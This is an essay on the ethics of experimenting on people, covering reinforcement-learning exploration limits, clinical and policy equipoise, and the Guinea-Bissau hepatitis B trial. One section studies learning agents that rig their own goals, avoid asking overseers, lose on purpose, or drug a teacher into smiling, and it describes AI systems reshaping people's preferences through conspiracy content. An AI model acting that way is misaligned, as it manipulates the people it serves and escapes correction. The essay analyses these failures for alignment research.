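*Conservative exploration* is meant for learners with nobody to ask. The learner may experiment as long as it doesn't fall too far behind a baseline, such as current medical practice. Earlier versions applied this limit to the average over all patients so far, so a learner could treat 99 patients conventionally and then let the hundredth bear the whole permitted shortfall. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) applies the limit to each patient separately.

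At each step of a patient's treatment, the method estimates how much worse the chosen action is, on average, than the baseline. The total of these shortfalls must, with high probability, stay within a fixed limit, and a good decision later in the treatment can't offset an earlier bad one. The baseline also improves as data come in. Once the learner has found a better treatment, it must give later patients that treatment or one only slightly worse.

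A learner that used up its budget at the start of every treatment would never learn about later decisions. So the method records the patient's condition when exploration stops, follows the baseline with the next patient until that patient reaches the same condition, and then resumes exploring. In a simulation of sepsis treatment built from hospital records, it stayed within the limit most of the time and broke it far less often than two comparison methods. In a simulation of HIV treatment, its best result was about as good as an ordinary learner's (3.84 million against 3.82 million on the simulation's scale), again with far fewer violations.

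The guarantee depends on two assumptions. Whatever the treatment, a patient must be able to get from any state of health to any other within half an episode on average, and no single step may use up more than half the budget. Neither assumption holds if a treatment can kill the patient. The budget also limits only expected losses, so an unlucky patient can still lose much more than the budget.

A supervisor who acts as a mentor has to be available whenever something unfamiliar comes up, and has to answer before the agent acts. Conservative exploration doesn't require anyone to be on call, but someone must decide how much each patient may lose, choose the reward that measures the loss, and make sure in advance that no permitted action can cause irreparable harm.

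That is hard to apply in a nursing home, where the carer is still trying to learn the right measure of a resident's losses. Dividing the exploration among several people works only if they are alike in the relevant way. One resident's dislike of early mornings is a much weaker guide to the next resident's preferences than one patient's response to a drug is to the next patient's response.

### When an agent can steer what it learns

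So far the resident's values have been a fixed fact for the carer to discover. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it, and for which this may not be true. They define a learning process as any rule that turns a history of actions and observations into probabilities for the candidate goals. It can have these properties:

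- A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent finds out but doesn't alter. If μ stands for a possible world, h for the history and R for a goal, then P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over the possible worlds.
- A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions changes which goal it can expect to end up with. Otherwise it is *unriggable*.

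Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. If the parents are sure to agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

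In an intermediate case, each parent's answer is decided by an independent coin toss. The child then has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable, but it is not uninfluenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of banking if it asks the mother and of medicine if it asks the father, so no fact about that world settles the right career.

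Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A weaker converse also holds. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that matches its expected goal after every history.

A riggable learning process can lead an agent to do things that are worse under every goal it might have. Suppose the child can score 10 if its goal is banking and only 1 if its goal is medicine. The mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the score by 1 whatever the goal.

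| | Result if banking is the right goal | Result if medicine is the right goal | Result by the goal the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever goal is right, but a child that maximizes the last column still asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this danger is general. A process is riggable exactly when its candidate goals can be relabelled so that the plan the agent rates best is certain to be worse, under every goal, than another plan it could have followed.

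A nursing home could create the same incentive by accident. Suppose a resident can't speak, and the home's rule is to phone relatives and record the first answer it gets about what the resident likes. The daughter would say quiet mornings, and the son would say outings. If managers judge staff by how well they meet the recorded preferences, staff have a reason to call the daughter first, since quiet mornings are easier to provide.

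An agent may also avoid asking what its goal should be. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that had asked neither gave banker and doctor equal weight in its goal. It pursued the banker's money without asking, which was worth 4.9 under its own goal and −0.1 under the goal either parent would have given it. Good's theorem, under which free information never lowers expected value, doesn't apply here because the answer would have replaced the agent's goal.

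Unriggable processes can go wrong too. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will reverse the goal because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making any learning process uninfluenceable by giving the agent the goal that people *would have* stated if it had followed some fixed default plan, or had never been switched on. The agent then gains nothing by influencing what people actually say, but someone has to work out what they would have said. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. If a resident can correct the carer at any time,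 the carer might lead them towards a convenient correction. But giving up the ability to make such corrections in return for a formal guarantee could be a poor trade.

An uninfluenceable process may also learn the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post introducing the paper, describes an agent that meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If the agent asks one at random what people want and treats the answer as correct, its learning process is proper, but half the time it learns the opposite of what people want. A reader of the post raised a different problem. An agent whose goal is fixed from the start as making its teacher smile can't influence that goal, but it has an incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

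### Experiences that change what people want

An honest carer can still change the resident. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is having a child. For an experience that only teaches, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit whose taste, on this view, nobody can learn from a description.

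People usually decide whether to have children by imagining what it would be like. Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) that this is not a rational way to choose, whatever the person decides. In an earlier version, *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?* (2012), she blamed this way of choosing and argued that decision theory could handle the problem if people made the decision differently.

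Critics reply that people can know a good deal beforehand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several versions of this reply. Someone who has brought up a much younger sibling has some idea of parenthood, although Paul answers that this person may already have had the transformative experience. People can also rely on others' reports, but they have to know which of those people they resemble. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who hasn't decided about the epidural can't simply assume a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. The carer's 40% chance that Routine B suits the resident has the same weakness if it is based on other residents' experiences.

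If the resident just doesn't know what B is like, that is a good reason to try it, since a week would be enough to find out. A change in the resident's core preferences is more of a problem because the numbers from before and after the trial are no longer on the same scale.

Asking can change preferences as well. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their preference was weak or uncertain. This is a problem for the carer, who has most reason to run a trial when the resident has shown no clear preference, because choosing may then change what the resident prefers.

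Living without options changes people's preferences too. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if someone has fitted it to what is available, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences formed under inequality at face value. A resident who has followed Routine A for years might be content with it partly because they have had no alternative. The carer's figure of 7 would then partly reflect that lack of choice, which is an argument for trying B.

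### Whose verdict counts

Suppose the resident now values Routine A at 7 a week and Routine B at 2. After one week of B, they would permanently value B at 12 and A at 4. If they never try B, their standards won't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for serving someone whose preferences can change in this way. The table applies these rules to a ten-week stay.

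| Rule | How the carer judges each plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | By the standards the resident starts with | A (70 against 20) |
| Final | By the standards the resident ends with | B (120 against 70) |
| Real-time | Each week by the standards held that week | B (110 against 70) |
| Myopic | One week at a time, by current standards | A (7 against 2) |
| Natural shifts | By the standards the resident would have had if left alone | A (70 against 20) |
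| Constrained real-time | Like real-time, but ruling out plans that alter the resident's standards | A |
| Privileged | By one set of standards picked as correct | Depends on the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Only plans at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards | A |

Carroll and colleagues find that each of these rules either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be of much use. In their example for the real-time rule, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first is worth −100 to him but turns him into a believer, so each later one is worth 100, and the total value is positive from the third one on.

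The initial rule seems safer but can lock people into their present views. If a therapy chatbot learned what to do from a client who approved of his own unhealthy thinking, it would keep encouraging that thinking. The rule can even lead an agent to change someone in ways that person will later judge to be worse. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that keeps acting on this ambition will push him to become one, and he will then hate the life.

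In Bob's story, the earlier self seems like the right judge, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look welcome. The resident's numbers would fit someone who made friends in the singing group just as well as someone who stopped asking to be left alone because the staff wore them down.

The carer therefore needs to know how the change came about before choosing between the two verdicts. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose answers to moral questions shift over time. An AI system should follow the later answers if they come from more careful thought, but it may be right to keep to the earlier ones if people have stopped weighing all the information in front of them.

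### Teaching and manipulation

Changing people can be acceptable. Teachers and therapists do it on purpose, and people often hire them for that reason. Kanwal and Tran give moral education and anti-smoking campaigns as cases in which institutions set out to shape what people want. Even if the agent does nothing, another year of Routine A will shape the resident, so the "doing nothing" in the table is an idealization that no real carer can carry out.

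The carer needs a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation. Approval afterwards can't be enough, since Bob the believer approves of what happened to him. Requiring approval beforehand would stop the chatbot from challenging its client's thinking and teachers from teaching anything a pupil doesn't yet care about. Unambiguous desirability in effect requires both, and also requires that the influence be desirable under every other set of preferences the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings only inaction would meet this standard. That strictness may be about right for choices that are both drastic and permanent.

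Kanwal and Tran propose a broader test. Changes in someone's values should be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in accurate beliefs, protected from manipulation and empowering. The manipulation condition doesn't help define manipulation, but the others distinguish the cases. Bob's new tastes depend on false beliefs. The resident who was worn down may have no false beliefs, but has less power than before to get what they want. The resident who made friends seems to meet every condition, as long as they could look back on how it happened without feeling tricked.

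The carer often makes these judgements, and may find the changed resident easier to look after. Someone with no stake in the result would be a better judge. The carer could also ask beforehand whether the resident minds trying something that might change what they enjoy, which would at least give the resident a say before any change.

Moving in small steps that the resident can reverse protects against many mistakes, but it protects less well against changing what the resident values. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that love often transforms people gradually. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows changes a person, yet decades later their preferences and plans are completely different. A resident might likewise go from a chat in the corridor to a seat at the back of the singing group, free to stop at any point, and come to dislike the quiet mornings they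 once enjoyed. The carer could bring Routine A back the next day, but the resident would no longer value it at 7.

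## The moral argument over whose uncertainty permits an experiment

A carer who tries Routine B risks giving someone a worse week, and possibly changing their tastes. Physicians take larger risks with patients in randomized trials. If a physician thinks treatment A is better and the trial compares it with B, about half of the physician's patients in the trial will get a treatment their own doctor would not have picked. The usual defence is equipoise, or uncertainty about which treatment is better, but some critics think uncertainty is the wrong test of whether a trial is permissible.

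### Fried's uncertain physician

Charles Fried, whose 1974 book brought the word "equipoise" into research ethics, thought the individual physician had to be uncertain. He believed fidelity to a patient meant giving them the treatment with the best expected effect on their health. London gives the example of two drugs that each have a 75% chance of helping. If drug A does more good when it works, the physician has to prescribe A. The physician may choose at random only if the drugs' expected benefits are equal.

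Expected benefits are almost never exactly equal. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called Fried's condition *theoretical equipoise* and argued that it makes trials nearly impossible to start or finish. Researchers plan a trial because the new treatment looks promising, so they may prefer it before the first patient enrols. If they do start out undecided, the first results will change that. Suppose a doctor initially considers every success rate equally likely for both drugs, and then the first patient on A recovers while the first on B does not. The doctor's estimated success rates move from one half each to two thirds for A and one third for B, so Fried's rule would end the trial after two patients.

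Many doctors feel uneasy about enrolling the last few patients in a trial whose result is nearly clear. Freedman replied that every pair of patients counts equally towards the final statistics, so these doctors should have felt uneasy after the first pair. Such unease was already part of the reason that a trial of breast cancer treatments closed after too few patients joined. Its investigators attributed much of the problem to not being in equipoise themselves.

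One remedy is to show the accumulating results only to an independent committee, so that the doctors stay undecided. Freedman objected that doctors have a duty to find out whatever bears on a patient's treatment. He compared agreeing not to look to failing to phone the laboratory for a patient's test results.

London adds that Fried's rule allows useless trials. If strong evidence already shows that A and B are equally good, a physician can be indifferent between them, and the trial can finish without teaching anyone anything.

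### Freedman's divided profession

Some writers proposed weakening the physician's duty instead. Paul Meier, a statistician, thought most people would give up a modest expected gain so that medicine could learn something valuable. The philosopher Don Marquis suggested that current practice might need an ethics that justified conscripting patients. Freedman called these proposals "counsels of desperation" and doubted that enough very ill patients would be as generous as Meier expected.

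His own solution was to look for uncertainty in the profession as a whole. *Clinical equipoise* exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will because a new treatment has appeared. Freedman set two conditions for an ethical trial:

- Clinical equipoise exists at the start.
- The design makes it reasonable to expect that the trial, if successfully completed, will settle the disagreement.

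Because a trial must be able to settle the disagreement, it can't use patients and procedures so unusual that ordinary doctors could not use the results. Clinical equipoise is also much harder to end than Fried's kind, because early results that favour A don't end it until they are strong enough to convince any open-minded clinician who knows them.

Under this standard, a physician can strongly prefer A and still enrol patients. Freedman imagines investigators telling an ethics committee that they would want A for themselves or their families, and he considers the trial ethical anyway. Doctors earn their licences by mastering knowledge that the profession shares, not by guessing well, and ignoring a private hunch is not malpractice. The patient could also just as easily have seen an equally competent doctor who prefers B. However, Freedman thinks a physician whose firm preference rests on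 more than a hunch may have to tell patients about it and explain that other experts disagree. A patient who trusts this doctor more than the profession can then decline to take part.

London adds that stopping a trial does not get patients the better treatment. They still get A or B depending on where they live, what their insurance covers or who is on call. Suppose an illness has 10,000 new patients a year, and 60% of doctors prescribe A for it while 40% prescribe B. One of the drugs saves ten more patients in every hundred, but nobody knows which.

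If B is better, switching everyone to it would save 600 lives a year. A trial that divides 1,000 patients evenly gives A, the worse drug in this case, to 500 of them, whereas their own doctors would have given it to 600. If A is better, the trial gives B to 100 more patients than ordinary practice would, causing about ten extra deaths. Once doctors know the result, switching everyone to A saves 400 lives a year.

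Those ten deaths are a harm caused by exploration, and clinical equipoise does not prevent them. The standard guarantees only that everyone in the trial gets a treatment that some competent doctors would have chosen for them. Fried demanded more, but patients who see whichever doctor is available can count on no more than this.

### Whether the patient's own doctor must also agree

Paul Miller and Charles Weijer argue in *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) that Fried and Freedman were answering different questions. A review committee uses Freedman's clinical equipoise to decide which trials society may approve, while a physician uses Fried's equipoise to decide what he or she may offer a particular patient. The committee reviews a trial before anyone enrols, so it can't know that one patient has weak kidneys and would do badly on drug B.

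Miller and Weijer later replaced Fried's demand for perfect balance with a looser *clinical judgment principle*. It lets a physician offer a patient a place in a trial unless the physician both believes this would be medically irresponsible and has evidence that ought to convince colleagues.

London objects that this principle holds doctors either to a lower standard than their ordinary duty to patients or to the same one. If the standard is lower, the principle doesn't reconcile trials with that duty, which is what Miller and Weijer set out to do. If it is the same, the principle seems as fragile as Fried's rule. London also worries that if the profession were bitterly divided, with each side considering the other's treatment irresponsible, a committee could approve a trial that no doctor could join. This worry seems less serious, because a doctor whose evidence has failed to persuade half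 the profession should at least hesitate before claiming that it ought to have done so.

Reviewers can apply the profession's judgement to individuals. London's version of clinical equipoise requires that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend each treatment in the trial for that particular participant. The statistician Joseph Kadane applied a similar idea in the 1990s by building decision models of several experts and using them to determine which treatments each participant could receive. Such a check would keep the patient with weak kidneys from receiving drug B, whatever their own doctor privately believed.

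### The case for limiting net risk instead

Other critics, including Franklin Miller, Howard Brody, Annette Rid and David Wendler, want to drop equipoise altogether. Miller and Brody argue that research differs from treatment because a physician chooses what is best for the patient, while an investigator follows a protocol to produce knowledge. On this view, requiring every part of a trial to match good medical care confuses the two and may encourage patients to confuse them too.

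The critics point to procedures that nobody performs for the participant's benefit, such as an extra biopsy. These plainly aren't good for the patient, and no expert is uncertain about that. Miller and Weijer accept them if the knowledge is worth the risk. London reports the critics' reply that if reviewers may weigh a participant's interests against society's for a biopsy, they may do the same for a drug.

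Their alternative is to look at *net risk*. Reviewers compare each part of the trial with what the participant could otherwise have had, and count any expected disadvantage as a net risk. They remove any risk the research doesn't need, check that the rest is below some limit and justified by the knowledge to be gained, and leave the decision to the informed participant.

Trials for minor complaints show why this approach is attractive. Suppose researchers want to test a new allergy drug against a placebo. Effective drugs already exist, so no expert thinks a placebo is the best treatment, and a strict reading of clinical equipoise forbids the trial. But a few weeks of sneezing is a small net risk, and an adult can reasonably accept it.

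In a 2017 BMJ debate, *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?*, Spencer Hey, London and Weijer defended equipoise against Rid and Franklin Miller, arguing that patients have an interest in competent care whether they are in a clinic or a trial. If experts disagree about the treatments, each treatment is broadly consistent with competent care, so a patient can join the trial without worrying about being disadvantaged. The net-risk approach can't guarantee this, since it allows some disadvantage if the patient agrees to it.

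London also gives a reply that doesn't depend on doctors' special duties. Economists and psychologists run randomized trials too, and it would be odd to judge the same risk differently because the person in charge has a medical degree. A doctor's duty is also a poor source of limits. If it forbids anything that harms the patient's health, it rules out removing a kidney from a living donor, and allowing kidney donation requires some further principle to determine which other sacrifices are acceptable.

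London therefore starts from the equal standing of participants and everyone else, and distinguishes two kinds of interest. *Basic interests* are interests in the capacities and freedoms people need to form, pursue and revise a life plan. *Personal interests* are the particular things people want within those plans. When illness threatens someone's basic interests, a trial must give them care that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend. Researchers may ask people to sacrifice personal interests if the research needs it and the participants consent. London compares risks to basic interests that come purely from research, such as those of a risky biopsy, with the risks society allows volunteer firefighters and other first responders to accept.

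The allergy trial passes this test too, so the two sides are closer than they first seem. They disagree mainly about the seriously ill patient who would accept a treatment that every expert considers somewhat worse. Reviewers who use net risk can weigh this patient's loss against the value of the knowledge. They are open about what the patient loses for the sake of learning, but they have to choose a limit on that loss, and the approach doesn't determine what the limit should be.

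### How opinion can divide

London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, argue that an even split among experts is neither necessary for equipoise nor ideal. They rate each expert's confidence that a new treatment is better than the standard one on a scale from 0 to 100%.

They then apply two tests. *Concern for welfare* requires at least a reasonable minority of informed experts on each side of 50%, so that nobody gets a treatment that all experts consider worse. *Social value* requires that the trial be likely to improve medical practice, and a trial can fail this test even if it passes the first.

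| Pattern of opinion | Likely reason | Value of a large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone near 50% | Good evidence that the treatments are about equal | Low, since there is little to learn |
| Everyone near 50% | Too little evidence to form a view | Low for now, since smaller or earlier studies could change many minds |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Competing theories about the same evidence | Possibly high, but a convincing design is hard to find |
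| Two camps | A question left open for too long | High, although the losing camp may reject the result |
| Most mildly prefer the standard treatment, a few strongly prefer the new one | A promising new treatment | Highest |

The drug tolbutamide illustrates the danger of waiting until there are two camps before running a trial. Doctors were already using it widely to treat pre-diabetes when investigators announced in 1970 that a well-run trial had found it ineffective and possibly harmful. Many physicians did not believe the result. London and colleagues suggest that an earlier trial, run when the drug had few committed supporters, might have avoided the long controversy.

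Vemurafenib, a drug for late-stage melanoma, illustrates the better moment for a trial. The standard drug extended life slightly and was hard on patients. Most experts probably still slightly preferred it, while a few expected much more from vemurafenib, which targets a particular mutation in the tumour. A good trial at this point can persuade the majority if the enthusiasts are right, or dampen the enthusiasm before it spreads if they are wrong.

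Clinical equipoise can justify a trial even when most experts think the new treatment is worse. London and colleagues do not say how many experts make up a reasonable minority, or whether a few people's strong confidence should count for more than many people's mild doubts. Their scale also does not show why experts disagree. Two experts may agree about everything a drug does and still disagree about whether its benefits are worth its side effects.

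### The hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau

In December 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention awarded $1.6 million for a trial that tested both of these open questions. Hepatitis B is a virus that can pass from mother to baby during birth and cause fatal liver disease years later. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends vaccinating babies at birth. Guinea-Bissau starts at six weeks and planned to add a birth dose in 2028. The Bandim Health Project, a long-standing Danish-Guinean research centre, wanted to compare the two schedules before then in about 14,000 newborns. A randomly chosen half would get an extra dose at birth, and all would get the usual doses at 6, 10 and 14 weeks.

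The researchers accepted that the birth dose prevents hepatitis B and wanted to study its other effects. Michigan Public's *A vaccine trial is called 'unethical' and a 'unique' opportunity* (2026) lists severe illness in the first weeks, eczema in the first two years and neurological differences before age five. Earlier studies in The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau had raised questions about a possible link to higher mortality, according to Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026).

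Researchers at the Bandim Health Project defended the trial in Freedman's terms. The project's *Ethical Questions About the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Trial in Guinea-Bissau* argues that experts can agree that a vaccine prevents a disease and still be uncertain about its overall effects. Its *Response to WHO Statement* (2026) adds that no child would get fewer vaccines than under national policy. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) estimates that perhaps 15% of the mothers, or 2,100 of the 14,000, are infected. About half of these mothers' babies would get a birth dose in the trial, and none would without it.

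WHO compared the trial with what the researchers could have done instead. It holds that researchers may withhold a proven vaccine only if no other design can answer a critical question, according to CIDRAP's *WHO criticizes CDC-funded vaccine study in Africa as unethical*. About 1,050 babies of infected mothers would have been in the group without a birth dose. CIDRAP's *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial* reports that up to 90% of unvaccinated babies exposed to the virus at birth develop a chronic infection, and 15% to 25% of those chronically infected die early of liver disease. The risk in the trial would have been lower, because not every infected mother passes on the virus and the babies would have been vaccinated at six weeks. But if the birth dose would have prevented chronic infection in just one in ten of these babies, withholding it would have meant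 about 105 chronic infections and 16 to 26 early deaths.

The two sides were therefore using different baselines. London accepts that the standard of care may depend on what a country's health system can provide. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, for example, a treatment strategy for West Africa did not have to match the best American intensive care unit. This argument is weaker in Guinea-Bissau, because the researchers were going to bring the vaccine and the staff to every birth in the trial. A shortage elsewhere in the country doesn't explain why they could not give it to half the newborns, so the only explanation left is the need for a comparison group.

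It is also doubtful that clinical equipoise existed. The researchers noted that some critics accused them of depriving children of a vital vaccine, while others accused them of exposing children to a harmful one. They took this clash as a sign that evidence was missing, but conflicting public accusations don't show that informed experts disagreed. Freedman gives the example of Laetrile, a discredited remedy whose supporters lobbied for trials. He thought such trials unethical because no expert clinicians supported the treatment.

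The hepatitis B researchers have a long publication record, so their case is less clear. More than 115 countries include the birth dose in their schedules, according to WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau*. A review led by the statistician Henrik Støvring found that the researchers had systematically overinterpreted their earlier trials, a conclusion they dispute. On the scale used by London and colleagues, most experts would be near one end and a few would be far from it. That could be the skewed pattern London's group considers ideal for a trial, or it could mean that there is no reasonable minority.

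Even the researchers were not in equipoise about the babies of infected mothers. If they knew that a mother was infected, they planned to leave her baby out of the trial and vaccinate it. But most mothers did not know whether they were infected, and the original plan did not include testing them. The trial's claim to equipoise for these babies therefore depended on not finding out which mothers were infected. The researchers did not plan to test because they could not guarantee long-term treatment for mothers who tested positive.

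The trial also might not have met Freedman's requirement that it settle the disagreement, because the researchers planned to follow the children for five years, which is too short to observe most deaths from liver disease. They would have had to combine their results with other evidence to determine whether the birth dose does more good than harm. The bioethicist Christine Grady thought the lack of a valuable question was perhaps the trial's biggest problem. The researchers say WHO representatives acknowledged in a meeting that the results could matter for future policy.

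Replacing equipoise with net risk would not have resolved the dispute. The delayed group faced no net risk compared with national policy, but some babies in it faced a risk of early death compared with vaccinating every baby at birth, and the consent would have come from their parents.

The government suspended the trial in January 2026. The health minister said the ethics committee that approved it lacked the necessary technical resources, and in February the foreign minister said the trial would not happen. The researchers then revised their plan. Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) adds hepatitis B tests for mothers and a placebo injection, and records approvals from the national ethics committee in July and a Danish university dean in October. Testing largely answers the objection about infected mothers, as long as their babies get the vaccine at birth.

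But the health minister said in October that the suspension was still in force. Police raided the research centre that month and seized vaccines, and by early November the trial had ended without government approval, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026). Officials are now considering introducing the birth dose in early 2027. If they do, the researchers can no longer argue that babies without it are getting the national standard of care.

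### What a lone agent's doubt permits

Fried's rule concerns only what the carer believes, so it applies directly to the nursing home carer, who has no profession to consult. With one week left, the carer must choose A, the best guess. With ten weeks left, a carer who is completely faithful to the resident should try B, because the expected gain over the later weeks exceeds the expected loss in the first. Fried's rule forbids the experiment only when the benefit goes to someone else. If the resident is leaving after a week and the home wants to try B to learn something for its next resident, the carer has to refuse, even though the expected loss is only 1.

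Taken literally, Freedman's standard never permits a trial of B for the sake of others, because there are no experts to disagree. Relatives and staff could stand in for them. If the daughter and the night nurse would honestly choose different routines, the resident's week may already depend on who is on duty, and a trial could settle which routine is better. If only the carer suspects that B would be better and everyone else who knows the resident favours A, Freedman would call the carer's suspicion a hunch and give it no weight.

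But Freedman discounted hunches because the profession has better evidence, and it isn't obvious that it has better evidence about what a resident enjoys. The philosopher Arthur Schafer had suggested that a patient's own values can restore equipoise when a doctor prefers one treatment. Freedman replied that a doctor who offers a treatment they consider inferior is practising bad medicine, even if the patient would accept it. The carer has no comparable expertise about the resident's tastes, so offering Routine B doesn't go against any professional judgement. Schafer's suggestion therefore seems much stronger here than it was in medicine.

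An agent acting alone might try to imitate Kadane by modelling what several well-informed people would recommend. This could reveal considerations it had missed, but all the models would come from the same agent and might share its mistakes. Similarly, a carer who gives B a 40% chance of being better is in a different position from a profession in which 40% of experts recommend B, because those experts may have noticed different things and a patient could go to one of them and get B.

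The net-risk approach gives a lone agent the most freedom. The carer can estimate that a week of B has an expected loss of 1, judge that this is small, and ask the resident. In medicine a committee checks the investigator's estimate, but the carer both makes the estimate and approves it, so this review would not catch a serious danger that the carer had overlooked.

London's distinction between basic and personal interests helps limit that problem. Singing groups and quiet mornings mostly involve personal interests, so the resident can decide whether to risk a disappointing week. If Routine B might also cause a fall, a basic interest is at stake, and experts can assess that risk. A carer who has nobody to ask about what the resident likes can still ask a physiotherapist whether the routine is safe to try.

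## When the disagreement is about values as well as facts

A physiotherapist can tell the carer how likely Routine B is to cause a fall, but not whether more company would make up for a slightly higher risk. Discussions of equipoise often avoid such questions by using examples in which two treatments differ in one respect, such as how many patients survive. When options differ in several respects, anyone who calls one better is also judging how much each difference matters.

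### Equipoise about an outcome and about an intervention

*Policy equipoise* is the philosopher Douglas MacKay's version of equipoise for government trials. It means meaningful uncertainty among relevant experts about which policy is superior. As with clinical equipoise, the experts don't have to be evenly divided. MacKay, in *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, asks what "superior" means when policies have several effects, and starts with a case like this:

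| | Outcome X | Outcome Y | Outcome Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Better | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Policy B | Worse | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The experts don't know which policy does more for Y or for Z, so they are in *outcome equipoise* about those two outcomes but not about X. But each household gets one whole policy or the other, so whether random assignment is permissible depends on *interventional equipoise*, which is uncertainty about which policy is better overall.

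The table alone can't show whether interventional equipoise exists. If X is whether children have enough to eat and the other outcomes are minor, A seems clearly better. If X is how long the application form takes and Y is the number of infant deaths, few people would say A is better.

The economist Edward Asiedu and three colleagues suggest that researchers should usually compare policies only on the problem the trial is about. Researchers then don't have to weigh everything that matters, but which policy counts as better depends on the topic they choose. Researchers studying malnutrition could withhold cash that they knew would get children into school, on the grounds that schooling wasn't their subject.

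The nursing home carer knows that Routine B would bring more company and earlier mornings, so there are no question marks in the cells. The carer doesn't know how much company and sleep matter to this resident, and that uncertainty belongs in a different part of the table. In a later table for planning real trials, MacKay leaves a space for it under the name of each outcome, marked "Value?".

### Letting each person weigh the outcomes

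The philosopher Fred Gifford would let patients weigh the benefits and side effects themselves. Suppose doctors know that treatment A extends life more than treatment B and that B has a milder side effect, but they are unsure about two other side effects. On Gifford's account, as MacKay describes it, A is superior for a particular patient if that patient prefers it after hearing all this. Researchers may randomly assign treatment to patients who are indifferent between the two.

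*In the Literature* (2004), a review in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, cites a related argument by Karlawish and Lantos that patients should have a greater say in whether equipoise exists. Patients bear the physical risk, so anyone who leaves them out of the decision should at least explain why.

Few patients will be exactly indifferent, though. Suppose A adds six months of life on average and causes constant nausea. A patient who would give up at most three months to avoid the nausea prefers A, and one who would give up a year prefers B. Only patients who would give up about six months could join the trial, and they might soon form a preference from early results. Fried's rule, which required doctors to be undecided, had the same weakness.

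MacKay adds two objections that apply to government trials. First, many of these trials go ahead without individual consent, so researchers can't enrol only people who are indifferent. Second, indifferent people may behave unusually. Someone who doesn't care whether they get cash or job training might use either one differently from someone who badly wants the training, so the results might not apply to the wider population. He thinks this second problem matters less in medicine, because a patient's values are unlikely to affect how their body responds to a drug.

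A trial that enrolled only residents who were indifferent between Routines A and B would be a poor way to learn about values, because it would include only the people to whom the choice mattered least.

### Looking for an option that is worse in every way

London's approach seems to need less weighing. In *The Integrative Approach to Managing Risk*, a chapter of his book *For the Common Good*, he says researchers may assign a person only to *admissible* options. An option is admissible if experts are uncertain or disagree about whether another option *dominates* it in protecting that person's basic interests.

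London's main example is a trial for women with advanced breast cancer, which compared standard chemotherapy with a much higher dose followed by a bone marrow transplant. Some doctors passionately supported the transplant, while others doubted that its benefits outweighed its heavy burdens. A patient who asked several doctors could have heard both that the transplant was her best option and that it wasn't. Since neither treatment clearly dominated the other, he thinks researchers could offer her a place in the trial.

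MacKay adapts this idea to public policy and calls it the *dominance view*. Under this view, policy A is superior to policy B only if experts can reasonably expect A to do better on every outcome that affects people's basic interests. MacKay acknowledges that London designed the test mainly for medicine and may not accept its extension to policy.

A trial in Zambia poses a problem for the dominance view. In 2010, the government began introducing a grant of about $12 a month for poor households with a child under five. Some households started receiving it in January 2011, while a randomly chosen control group had to wait. Researchers already had good evidence that cash grants increase consumption, food security and school enrolment, but they were unsure about the effects on children's health and nutrition, so the grant didn't dominate having no grant. On the dominance view, the government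 could therefore have made the control group wait even if it had enough money to pay everyone at once. MacKay rejects this because people have a strong claim to help that is known to reduce hunger.

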